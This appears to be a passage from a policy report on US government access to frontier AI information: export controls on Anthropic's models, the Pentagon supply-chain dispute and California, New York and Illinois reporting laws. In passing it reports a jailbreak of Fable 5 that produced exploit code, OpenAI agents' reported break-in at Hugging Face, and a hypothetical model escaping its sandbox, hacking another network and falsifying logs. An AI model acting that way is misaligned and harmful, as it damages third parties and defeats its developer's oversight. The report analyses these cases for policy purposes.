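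Politics is also a concern, because officials choose whom to investigate. Andrew Ferguson runs the FTC while helping to lead the president's AI task force, and Trump dismissed the commission's two Democratic members in March 2025. That August, a federal judge blocked an FTC demand to Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, finding that it was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. Jordan's questions about censorship also had more to do with a partisan dispute than with dangerous models. The pressure on OpenAI, however, comes from both parties. California's attorney general is a Democrat, while Republicans lead the inquiries in Iowa and Texas and brought Florida's lawsuit against the company (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

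## The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export control law to take two Anthropic models off the market within hours, whereas investigations by the FTC or a state usually take months. Anthropic promised to share more with officials as part of the settlement that restored the models. Congress wrote export control law to keep technology away from foreign adversaries. Officials get information through it mainly because a company that needs a licence has to explain what it wants to export and to whom.

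### The 18-day shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. A person close to the company said the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

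Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. An administration official told Axios that the government tried to get Anthropic to pause the release and failed.

At 5:21 pm on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the order as covering every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its foreign employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

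Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily after that. On June 26 Lutnick let organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He could change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he withdrew all the controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

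The two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was. David Sacks said the technique had made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the controls.

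Officials seem to have learned of the problem from Amazon, even though the government had tested the model itself. But Baran (2026) writes in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that NSA reviewers had also raised concerns. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI.

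### The legal instrument

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a notice to a particular company that it needs a licence for particular transactions. These letters take effect immediately, without public comment, and BIS had earlier used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. Kessler said that BIS did not need the other departments' approval to send one, although it normally needs their approval when deciding on a licence.

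Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties.

He cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second is a section of the Export Administration Regulations, which implement the act. That section lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia.

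### How a licence produces information

Export law covers software and technical knowledge as well as goods, so emailing controlled designs to Germany is an export. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. An Indian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco may therefore need a licence to see a file that an American colleague can open without one.

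A company applies for a licence through a BIS website. It must describe the item, name the recipients and state the intended use. For technology, it must also attach a letter explaining where and in what form the recipients will use it, exactly what technical information they will get, and whether something comparable is available abroad. If the recipient is a foreign employee, BIS also expects the company to explain how it will prevent access to anything the licence does not cover.

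Officials can ask further questions and attach conditions, such as a security plan or regular reports. The company must keep records of its exports for five years and produce them on request. The 2018 act also lets BIS inspect records and subpoena documents and witnesses. A company that lies to BIS risks criminal penalties. Unlike the Defense Production Act, the 2018 act has no expiry date.

In an application for Mythos 5, Anthropic would therefore have told officials what the model could do, which foreigners would use it and how the company planned to stop others from using it. CAISI could have tested the model to check some of the answers. But BIS has up to 90 days to decide on an application or refer it to the president, and nothing public suggests BIS ever granted Anthropic a licence.

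Officials got their information through the talks instead. Anthropic reviewed Amazon's evidence with them and built a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards. In his June 30 letter, Lutnick recorded Anthropic's promises to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to inform it of malicious activity.

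In a more detailed public announcement, Anthropic promised the government early access to models that significantly advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to notify officials of serious jailbreaks and to supply computing power for government tests.

These promises are easier to enforce than those in an ordinary testing agreement, because Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke them. But they bind only Anthropic, and Spencer Fane notes that their specific terms remain undisclosed. Lutnick also set no criteria for deciding whether Anthropic had kept them.

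### What officials would still miss

BIS can write to a company only about a model it knows about, and Fable 5 was already on sale when Lutnick acted. If a developer trains a model in Texas and only its American staff use it, the company exports nothing and need not tell BIS anything. A licence application would also reveal little about the next training run.

Foreign staff are a partial exception. Frontier developers employ many of them, so a licence requirement for an unreleased model would force a company to tell the government who uses it long before the public hears of it. But Rozenshtein (2026) warns in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such controls could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problems that worry the government, and make it harder to recruit foreign talent.

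No general rule now requires this kind of licence. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have controlled the weights of unpublished models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The Trump administration never enforced it. On November 19, 2026, the administration formally rescinded most of the rule, including the control-list entry for weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

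The November rule gives BIS information about some hardware abroad. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, but exempts shipments to American-owned companies there if the exporter files reports. BIS might therefore learn that an American developer was building a large data centre in Malaysia, but not what the developer planned to train in it.

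### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials since before the controls on Anthropic. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), two White House offices asked the company to release it first to a small group of approved partners. On June 24, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

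The limited preview began on June 26, the day Lutnick eased the controls on Mythos 5. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that about 20 companies took part and that the government had approved them. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) states only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government. OpenAI added that such a process should not become "the long-term default". On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

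Officials had seen GPT-5.6 before its release, and there is no sign that they used a legal order. A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities, not because the administration had suddenly become stricter.

### The de facto licensing argument

In August, the Center for American Progress, a think tank aligned with the Democrats, argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the review of frontier models had become "voluntary" in name only. It conceded that no single step had created a licensing regime, but argued that the export controls, the staged release of GPT-5.6 and the secret August framework together amounted to one. It feared that a president could hold back one company's model while clearing a model from a rival in which his family had invested.

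Kessler's testimony supports much of this. When a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler replied that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict models whose developers bypassed the process in the June executive order, and that companies now knew this, according to S&P Global. Lutnick also wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

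The administration responds that the controls were a last resort against one company that had refused to deal with a specific danger. The June order rejects mandatory licensing, and Lutnick lifted the controls in less than three weeks. The think tank also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

Anthropic wants Congress to give the government the power to block unsafe models, through a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. OpenAI went along with the request about GPT-5.6 as a temporary step towards a wider release.

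The think tank seems right that developers now take a serious risk if they release a powerful model without first showing it to officials. But the arrangement gives companies less security than a licence would. If the person close to Anthropic is right, the government had approved Fable 5 and then forced it offline three days after its release. A licensing law would normally set out what an applicant must prove and when officials can revoke approval.

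### Limits on the power

Lutnick relied on a rule about military intelligence agencies in particular countries but applied it to every foreigner in the world, including Canadians and Britons. Mayer Brown calls this unprecedented. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for the evidence of a military intelligence risk and asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires (Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026)).

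Using a model over the internet may not be an export. Anthropic's customers send questions and receive answers, while the weights stay on the company's servers. BIS said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked the power to regulate it.

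Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how Commerce might respond. A foreign lab can train its own model on another model's answers to huge numbers of questions, so access could eventually give away some of the technology. But the deemed export rule does not cover object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The essay concludes that the mere possibility of copying a model through its answers is a weak basis for treating access as a release. Rozenshtein suggests that some answers, such as working attack code, might themselves count as controlled technology, but Lutnick restricted the models as a whole.

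Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with developers in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, and no court appears to have ruled on the argument. Export decisions are harder to challenge than most agency actions because the 2018 act exempts them from the general law on judicial review. A company can still argue that officials exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution.

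The export regulations do not cover published technology and software. A developer that posts a model's weights for anyone to download therefore needs no licence and does not have to give BIS an explanation. According to the Harvard essay, Anthropic might have used this exception for Fable 5. That seems doubtful, since the company had sold access to the model without publishing it.

The exception also reflects the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In the 1990s the government required licences to export encryption software, and researchers who wanted to publish their code sued. A federal appeals panel in California ruled in 1999 that the rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before it happens. The full court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger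 v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

Model weights are harder to classify as speech. Nobody writes them line by line, and a person who reads them learns almost nothing, but researchers publish and study them. Courts allow more regulation of what code does than of the ideas it expresses. A ban on publishing weights would probably face a stronger First Amendment challenge than a limit on foreigners' use of a paid service. Requiring a company to answer BIS's questions raises a separate compelled-speech issue.

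## Federal contracts and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A federal agency can require a developer to disclose information as a condition of buying its AI model. The agency can do this without a new law or any suspicion of wrongdoing, as long as the developer wants the sale. But one of the government's main contracts with a frontier developer broke down in early 2026, in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over how the Pentagon could use the model.

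### How a buyer obtains information

Before buying a model, an agency can require bidders to supply documentation, submit the model for testing and pass a security review. The contract can then require the seller to keep records, admit auditors, give notice of changes to the model and report incidents by a deadline. A seller that knowingly lies to get paid risks a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages. The agency can also end the contract.

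These checks can be thorough. Anthropic received its Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Cloud providers and the Defense Department also tested each new Claude model before the military used it, giving it prompts that imitated real tasks and comparing its behaviour with baselines and human answers. Anthropic did not run or supervise these tests, and the department could refuse to deploy a model that did badly.

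### The terms in force

The main memorandum on buying AI from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, M-25-22 of April 2025, directs agencies to test proposed systems where practicable and to include contract terms for monitoring them after purchase. Vendors may not train publicly available models on non-public government data without the agency's consent. The memorandum does not cover national security systems.

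A second memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, implements President Trump's order against "woke AI". An agency buying a language model must obtain at least its acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, guidance for users and a way to report unsuitable answers. The agency can ask for more, including the hidden instructions the model receives and the results of bias tests. Frontier developers already publish much of the minimum, and the memorandum is about political neutrality, so an agency could comply and still learn little about risks such as hacking or loss of control.

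The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government, published a stricter draft clause in March 2026. Sellers would have had to disclose the AI systems they used on a contract, report security incidents within 72 hours and let the government use the AI for any lawful purpose. It is unclear how many contracts now contain such terms.

Defence contractors must already report a cyber incident within 72 hours if it affects protected military information on their networks. Like the SEC's rule on cybersecurity incidents, this requirement would usually not cover a model's attack on another company.

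In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. These were prototype agreements, which are exempt from most procurement rules, so many standard clauses apply only if the parties include them. The full texts are not public.

### Anthropic's two limits

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Its terms of use came to permit offensive cyber operations but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically. It also could not see the military's prompts, so it had little idea how the Pentagon was using its model.

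In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its model, Claude. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended them by arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

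Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to an account that the government does not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

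Anthropic was in a weak position because its competitors had been more accommodating. It was the last of its peers not supplying a new internal military network, according to Courthouse News Service's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026), an Associated Press story. Amodei still rejected the Pentagon's ultimatum on February 26.

### What the Defense Production Act could compel

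Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I of the Defense Production Act, which can force companies to do business with the government, rather than section 705, which lets officials demand information. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that Title I contains two kinds of power. The president can require companies to fill government orders first, which is routine. He can also make companies accept contracts and can allocate materials, services and facilities on conditions he chooses. Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

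Whether the government could use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic depends on what the Pentagon demanded. If it wanted the existing model without the two contractual limits, it could argue that this was the same product on different terms. Anthropic could reply that the limits were part of its service and that it did not sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. The act's regulations normally let a company reject an order for something it does not supply. Rozenshtein thinks neither side was certain to win, but that the broad wording of the allocation power arguably favoured the government.

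An order to retrain Claude without its built-in safeguards would have been harder to defend, because a retrained model looks more like a new product. Rozenshtein compares it to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York rejected one of those attempts. The government would have had a better argument against Anthropic than it had against Apple, because the Defense Production Act, unlike the law the FBI relied on, expressly allows some compulsion. Forced retraining would also have raised untested questions about free speech.

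Hegseth chose the supply chain designation instead of invoking the Defense Production Act, so no court ruled on how the act would apply. But his threat to invoke it worried the act's supporters. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using it against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). If a fight over forced sales led Congress to let the act lapse, officials could also lose section 705.

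### The designation and the two lawsuits

At 3:47 pm on February 27, more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies such as the Pentagon had six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even if it had nothing to do with defence.

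The formal determination followed on March 3. It rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the undersecretary who had negotiated with Amodei. Michael wrote that Anthropic could alter or disable its model during military operations. He also cited the company's statements to the press and questions its leaders had raised about Claude's use in an operation. The day after the determination, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

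Hegseth had invoked two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, August 27, 2026 | For the Pentagon by 2 to 1, September 25, 2026 |
| What makes a supplier a risk | An adversary might sabotage or subvert a system | Anyone might manipulate a product so that it fails to work, even with good motives |
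| Why officials acted | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | The court struck down this designation, the government-wide ban and the wider contractor boycott | Anthropic remains excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain |

Much of the argument was about what the Pentagon could know about a model it had bought. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic had shown that it could not change or shut down a deployed model. The remaining concern was that the company might train a future version to behave differently without telling anyone. Judge Rita Lin observed that the government's record did not explain why the Pentagon's own tests would miss such a change.

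The appeals court was more sympathetic to the Pentagon. The majority thought the department would always need new versions and could not use models "trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The judges also let Hegseth make "a clean break" instead of examining every contractor's possible uses of Claude. A right to inspect Anthropic's training records might have eased some of the department's fears, but Lin found nothing in the record showing what milder measures officials had considered.

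Supporters of the Pentagon think the military needs more certainty than tests can provide. The appeals court's majority warned that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause an operation to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, feared that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

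On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed similar rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. For now, Anthropic seems to be in the position MeriTalk described in April, after the courts first split. It cannot have Pentagon contracts but can work with other agencies, and defence contractors can use Claude for non-Pentagon work.

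### What the break cost the government

The dispute was about terms of use, and neither side was asking for more information about unreleased models, but it put the government's access at risk. Within days of Trump's order, the Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began to drop Claude. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, paused work that used Anthropic's models and sent the company stop-work orders. The agency's scientists are among the few people who can judge whether a model's answers about nuclear weapons are dangerous.

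Lin's preliminary injunction halted most of these measures on March 26, but the Pentagon could still change suppliers. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September the Pentagon was about to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models. Once the Pentagon stops using Claude, it has less reason to test each new version, and Anthropic has no contractual reason to help.

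Anthropic briefed officials on Claude Mythos Preview and then gave government partners access to the model. News reports cited by the court indicated that the NSA had begun to deploy it in April, even though the NSA is part of the department that had declared Anthropic a security risk. Anthropic and the White House also held talks about working together, which the company called "productive and constructive". The government kept some visibility into Anthropic's newest model largely because Anthropic chose to cooperate and the courts had limited the ban.

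### The June 2026 national security memorandum

Trump signed a national security memorandum on AI on June 5, three days after his executive order on voluntary model reviews. The memorandum directs agencies including the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to build "deep, proactive" relationships with AI companies, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). The main aim is to get new models to national security staff faster. The memorandum also directs senior officials, including Hegseth and the NSA director, to work with companies to protect models and data centres from foreign theft and sabotage.

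That security work could show officials how a developer guards its weights, if the developer agrees to take part. Klare (2026) dates the memorandum June 6 and reports in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* that it also requires rigorous testing of the AI systems that national security agencies adopt.

The memorandum bans the use of AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" of Americans. Anthropic wanted a broader limit that also covered mass surveillance allowed by law. The memorandum also lets agencies end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against administration policy. Klare connects this power with the Anthropic dispute and expects officials to use it against contracts that contain unauthorised corporate restrictions. A supplier that depends on a federal contract may answer officials' questions more readily, but it may also hesitate to tell them that its model is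 unfit for a task they favour.

### How much money is at stake

The Pentagon's contracts are small compared with frontier developers' revenue. Each of the 2025 agreements was worth at most $200 million, and Anthropic's ran for two years, or at most $100 million a year. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion in late November 2026, so a contract paying $100 million a year would supply about 0.2% of it. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter, or about $185 million a day, so it took in the full value of its Pentagon agreement in about 26 hours.

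Anthropic was smaller when the dispute began, but Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth's Anthropic Threat* (2026) already described it as a $380 billion company. Sales to civilian agencies were worth even less to it directly. *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA's deal cost agencies $1 per user and was due to run until October 31. At that price, two million users would have brought in $2 million, about what Anthropic earned from other customers in 15 minutes.

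The government had far more leverage over Anthropic through other companies than through the Pentagon agreement. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would be 20 times the agreement's annual value. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. But much of this pressure came from Hegseth's ban on all dealings between Anthropic and military contractors, and Lin ruled that Hegseth had no authority to impose it.

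Federal work also brings a developer prestige and contact with government experts. These benefits may persuade a company to accept an incident clause or an extra round of tests, but probably not to reveal research it considers worth many billions of dollars.

### What a contract leaves out

A contract normally covers the product the government buys, not the research behind it. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, the day Hegseth met Amodei. The court's account of the meeting does not mention the model, and a contract for Claude Gov would not ordinarily have required Anthropic to disclose the model's existence.

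Even if an agency tests the version it bought, it may learn little about the developer's other models. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its requests because the agency was using the commercial model rather than one adapted for government. Differences between a government version and an internal research model could be larger. An agency could ask for contract terms that cover internal models, but those terms would bind only developers that chose to sell to the government.

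Still, procurement rules can spread beyond the government. In 1993 President Clinton told agencies to buy computers that met the Energy Star standard for saving power, and the label soon became common on computers sold to everyone. Manufacturers often find it cheaper to make one product that satisfies their most demanding customer than to make two. Similarly, an AI developer that had to prepare test reports and an incident procedure for the Pentagon could offer them to banks and hospitals, whose lawyers might then start to insist on them. A uniform demand can also spread quickly through a small industry. By late February, other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's "any lawful use" terms for unclassified work, and xAI had accepted them for classified work too.

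However, the government was a much larger customer for computer makers in 1993 than it is for OpenAI today. Developers also already build separate versions of their models for national security work, and they could similarly limit any unwelcome reporting terms to government contracts. Reporting terms are most likely to spread to private contracts where customers want the same information, such as how often a model fails or whether an attacker has stolen their data. A bank has much less reason to ask what unreleased models are doing inside an AI company's laboratories.

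## Reporting duties in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report certain risks and incidents, even if they sell nothing to the government. California's law has applied since January 1, 2026, and the other two take effect on January 1, 2027. The reports go to state offices, which can pass some of them to federal agencies but do not have to.

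### What the laws require

The New York and Illinois laws take much of their wording from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. On March 27, 2026, she signed amendments that aligned it with SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed his state's law, SB 315, in July 2026.

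The laws cover companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, counting those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most duties apply only to large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Anthropic is probably covered because of its biggest models, but according to its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations.

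The laws mainly address catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model helps cause by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by evading its developer's or user's control.

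A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces these risks, and must follow it. The framework must cover the security of unreleased weights, the use of outside assessors and the risks of internal use, but each company chooses its own standards. When the company releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. The company may redact trade secrets and security details.

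| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Receiving office | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management and homeland security agency; for incidents, also the Attorney General |
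| Public documents | Framework and a report on each released model | The same | The same, plus a redacted audit report each year |
| Private reports on internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the agency accepts |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has grounds to believe one occurred | The same as New York |
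| Whistleblower rules | Yes, for safety staff | None in the act | Yes, for safety staff |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York |
| State's first summary of incidents | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 | January 1, 2029 |

Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties. A single fine would hardly matter to a company as large as Anthropic, though a public lawsuit might. The main penalty clauses cover only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hid an incident would break the law but would not face these fines.

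The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is the only one of the three states' laws that requires an independent audit. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the state normally gets a redacted report. New York dropped a similar requirement after months of negotiations and heavy industry lobbying, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

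### Internal deployment

The private reports on internal use summarize "any assessment" of catastrophic risk that the developer has made. The laws do not set a minimum standard for the assessment or list what the summary must contain. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) warns that such a rule can reward a developer for assessing risks less rigorously, or not at all. The developer's framework limits this problem somewhat, because it must explain how the developer assesses internal use, and the developer can be fined for ignoring it.

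Quarterly summaries may also come too late. A developer that filed on February 15 and again on May 15 could use a model internally for six weeks, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, and announce it between the two reports.

### Whistleblower protection

SB 53 bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, or people in the company with the authority to address the problem. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and tell the employee each month what they have done about the report.

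If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The Illinois law has similar protections but lacks this rule on proof.

Both laws protect only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the group. A server engineer who notices a model evading its monitors might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report legal violations, but a dangerous model may not violate any law. New York's general law also covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

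SB 53's list of people to whom employees can report does not include private evaluators such as METR. The act would therefore probably not protect a researcher fired for sharing information with METR, even if the researcher worked on safety.

### A model escapes during a test

Suppose that on Monday, January 11, 2027, a large developer is testing an unreleased model's hacking abilities. At 9 am, staff discover that the model has escaped its sandbox (an isolated test environment) and entered another company's network. It has copied some files and caused $2 million in damage, but nobody has been hurt.

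If the model used no more than 10^26 operations, none of the three laws requires a report. If it used more, the developer must decide whether this was a "critical safety incident". The laws define four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
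- a model's use of deception against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first three do not apply, because there are no injuries and the damage is far below $1 billion. The fourth is harder to judge. Arnold and Llerena concluded that it arguably did not require OpenAI to report the break-in at Hugging Face. A model that exploits a software flaw may simply be using every available means to finish its task, without deceiving anyone. Even if it did deceive its developer, a break-in with limited damage may not demonstrate a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

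Sources also disagree about whether it matters that the incident happened during a test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the exclusion arguably does not apply, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not to provoke deception. Either way, OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably conclude that the company does not have to report the incident to any of the three states.

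If the model also falsified its activity logs to hide the escape, and its methods would work against a power company, the fourth category probably applies. If the staff know all this on Monday morning, the developer must report to New York and Illinois by 9 am on Thursday, January 14, and to California by Tuesday, January 26. If the incident also put lives at immediate risk, the developer would have to warn the police or another suitable authority by 9 am on Tuesday, January 12.

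These deadlines depend on when the developer finds out about an incident, and OpenAI reportedly found out about its agents' attack only from Hugging Face. A company that monitors its models badly may therefore have a later deadline than one that monitors them well.

In the first version of the incident, federal officials would learn nothing through the state laws. They might still hear about it from the victim, through a call to the FBI, or from the developer, if it volunteered the information. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities about the Hugging Face attack.

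In the second version, a state could forward the developer's report. But the report has to contain little more than the date, a short description of the incident and the reasons it qualifies. Officials might still not know how strong the sandbox was, how long the model was outside it, which safeguards the developer had switched off or whether the model had escaped before.

The definition also leaves out some serious thefts. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, none of the three laws would require the developer to report the theft.

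### What has happened in practice

The Hugging Face break-in was the first major test of SB 53. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED in July that he still considered it strong. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that by September he was calling the choice of this narrower law over his earlier bill, SB 1047, a mistake.

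On August 21, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another company's security and expose its confidential information. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the legislative session was in its final days. There is no clear sign that the amendment passed.

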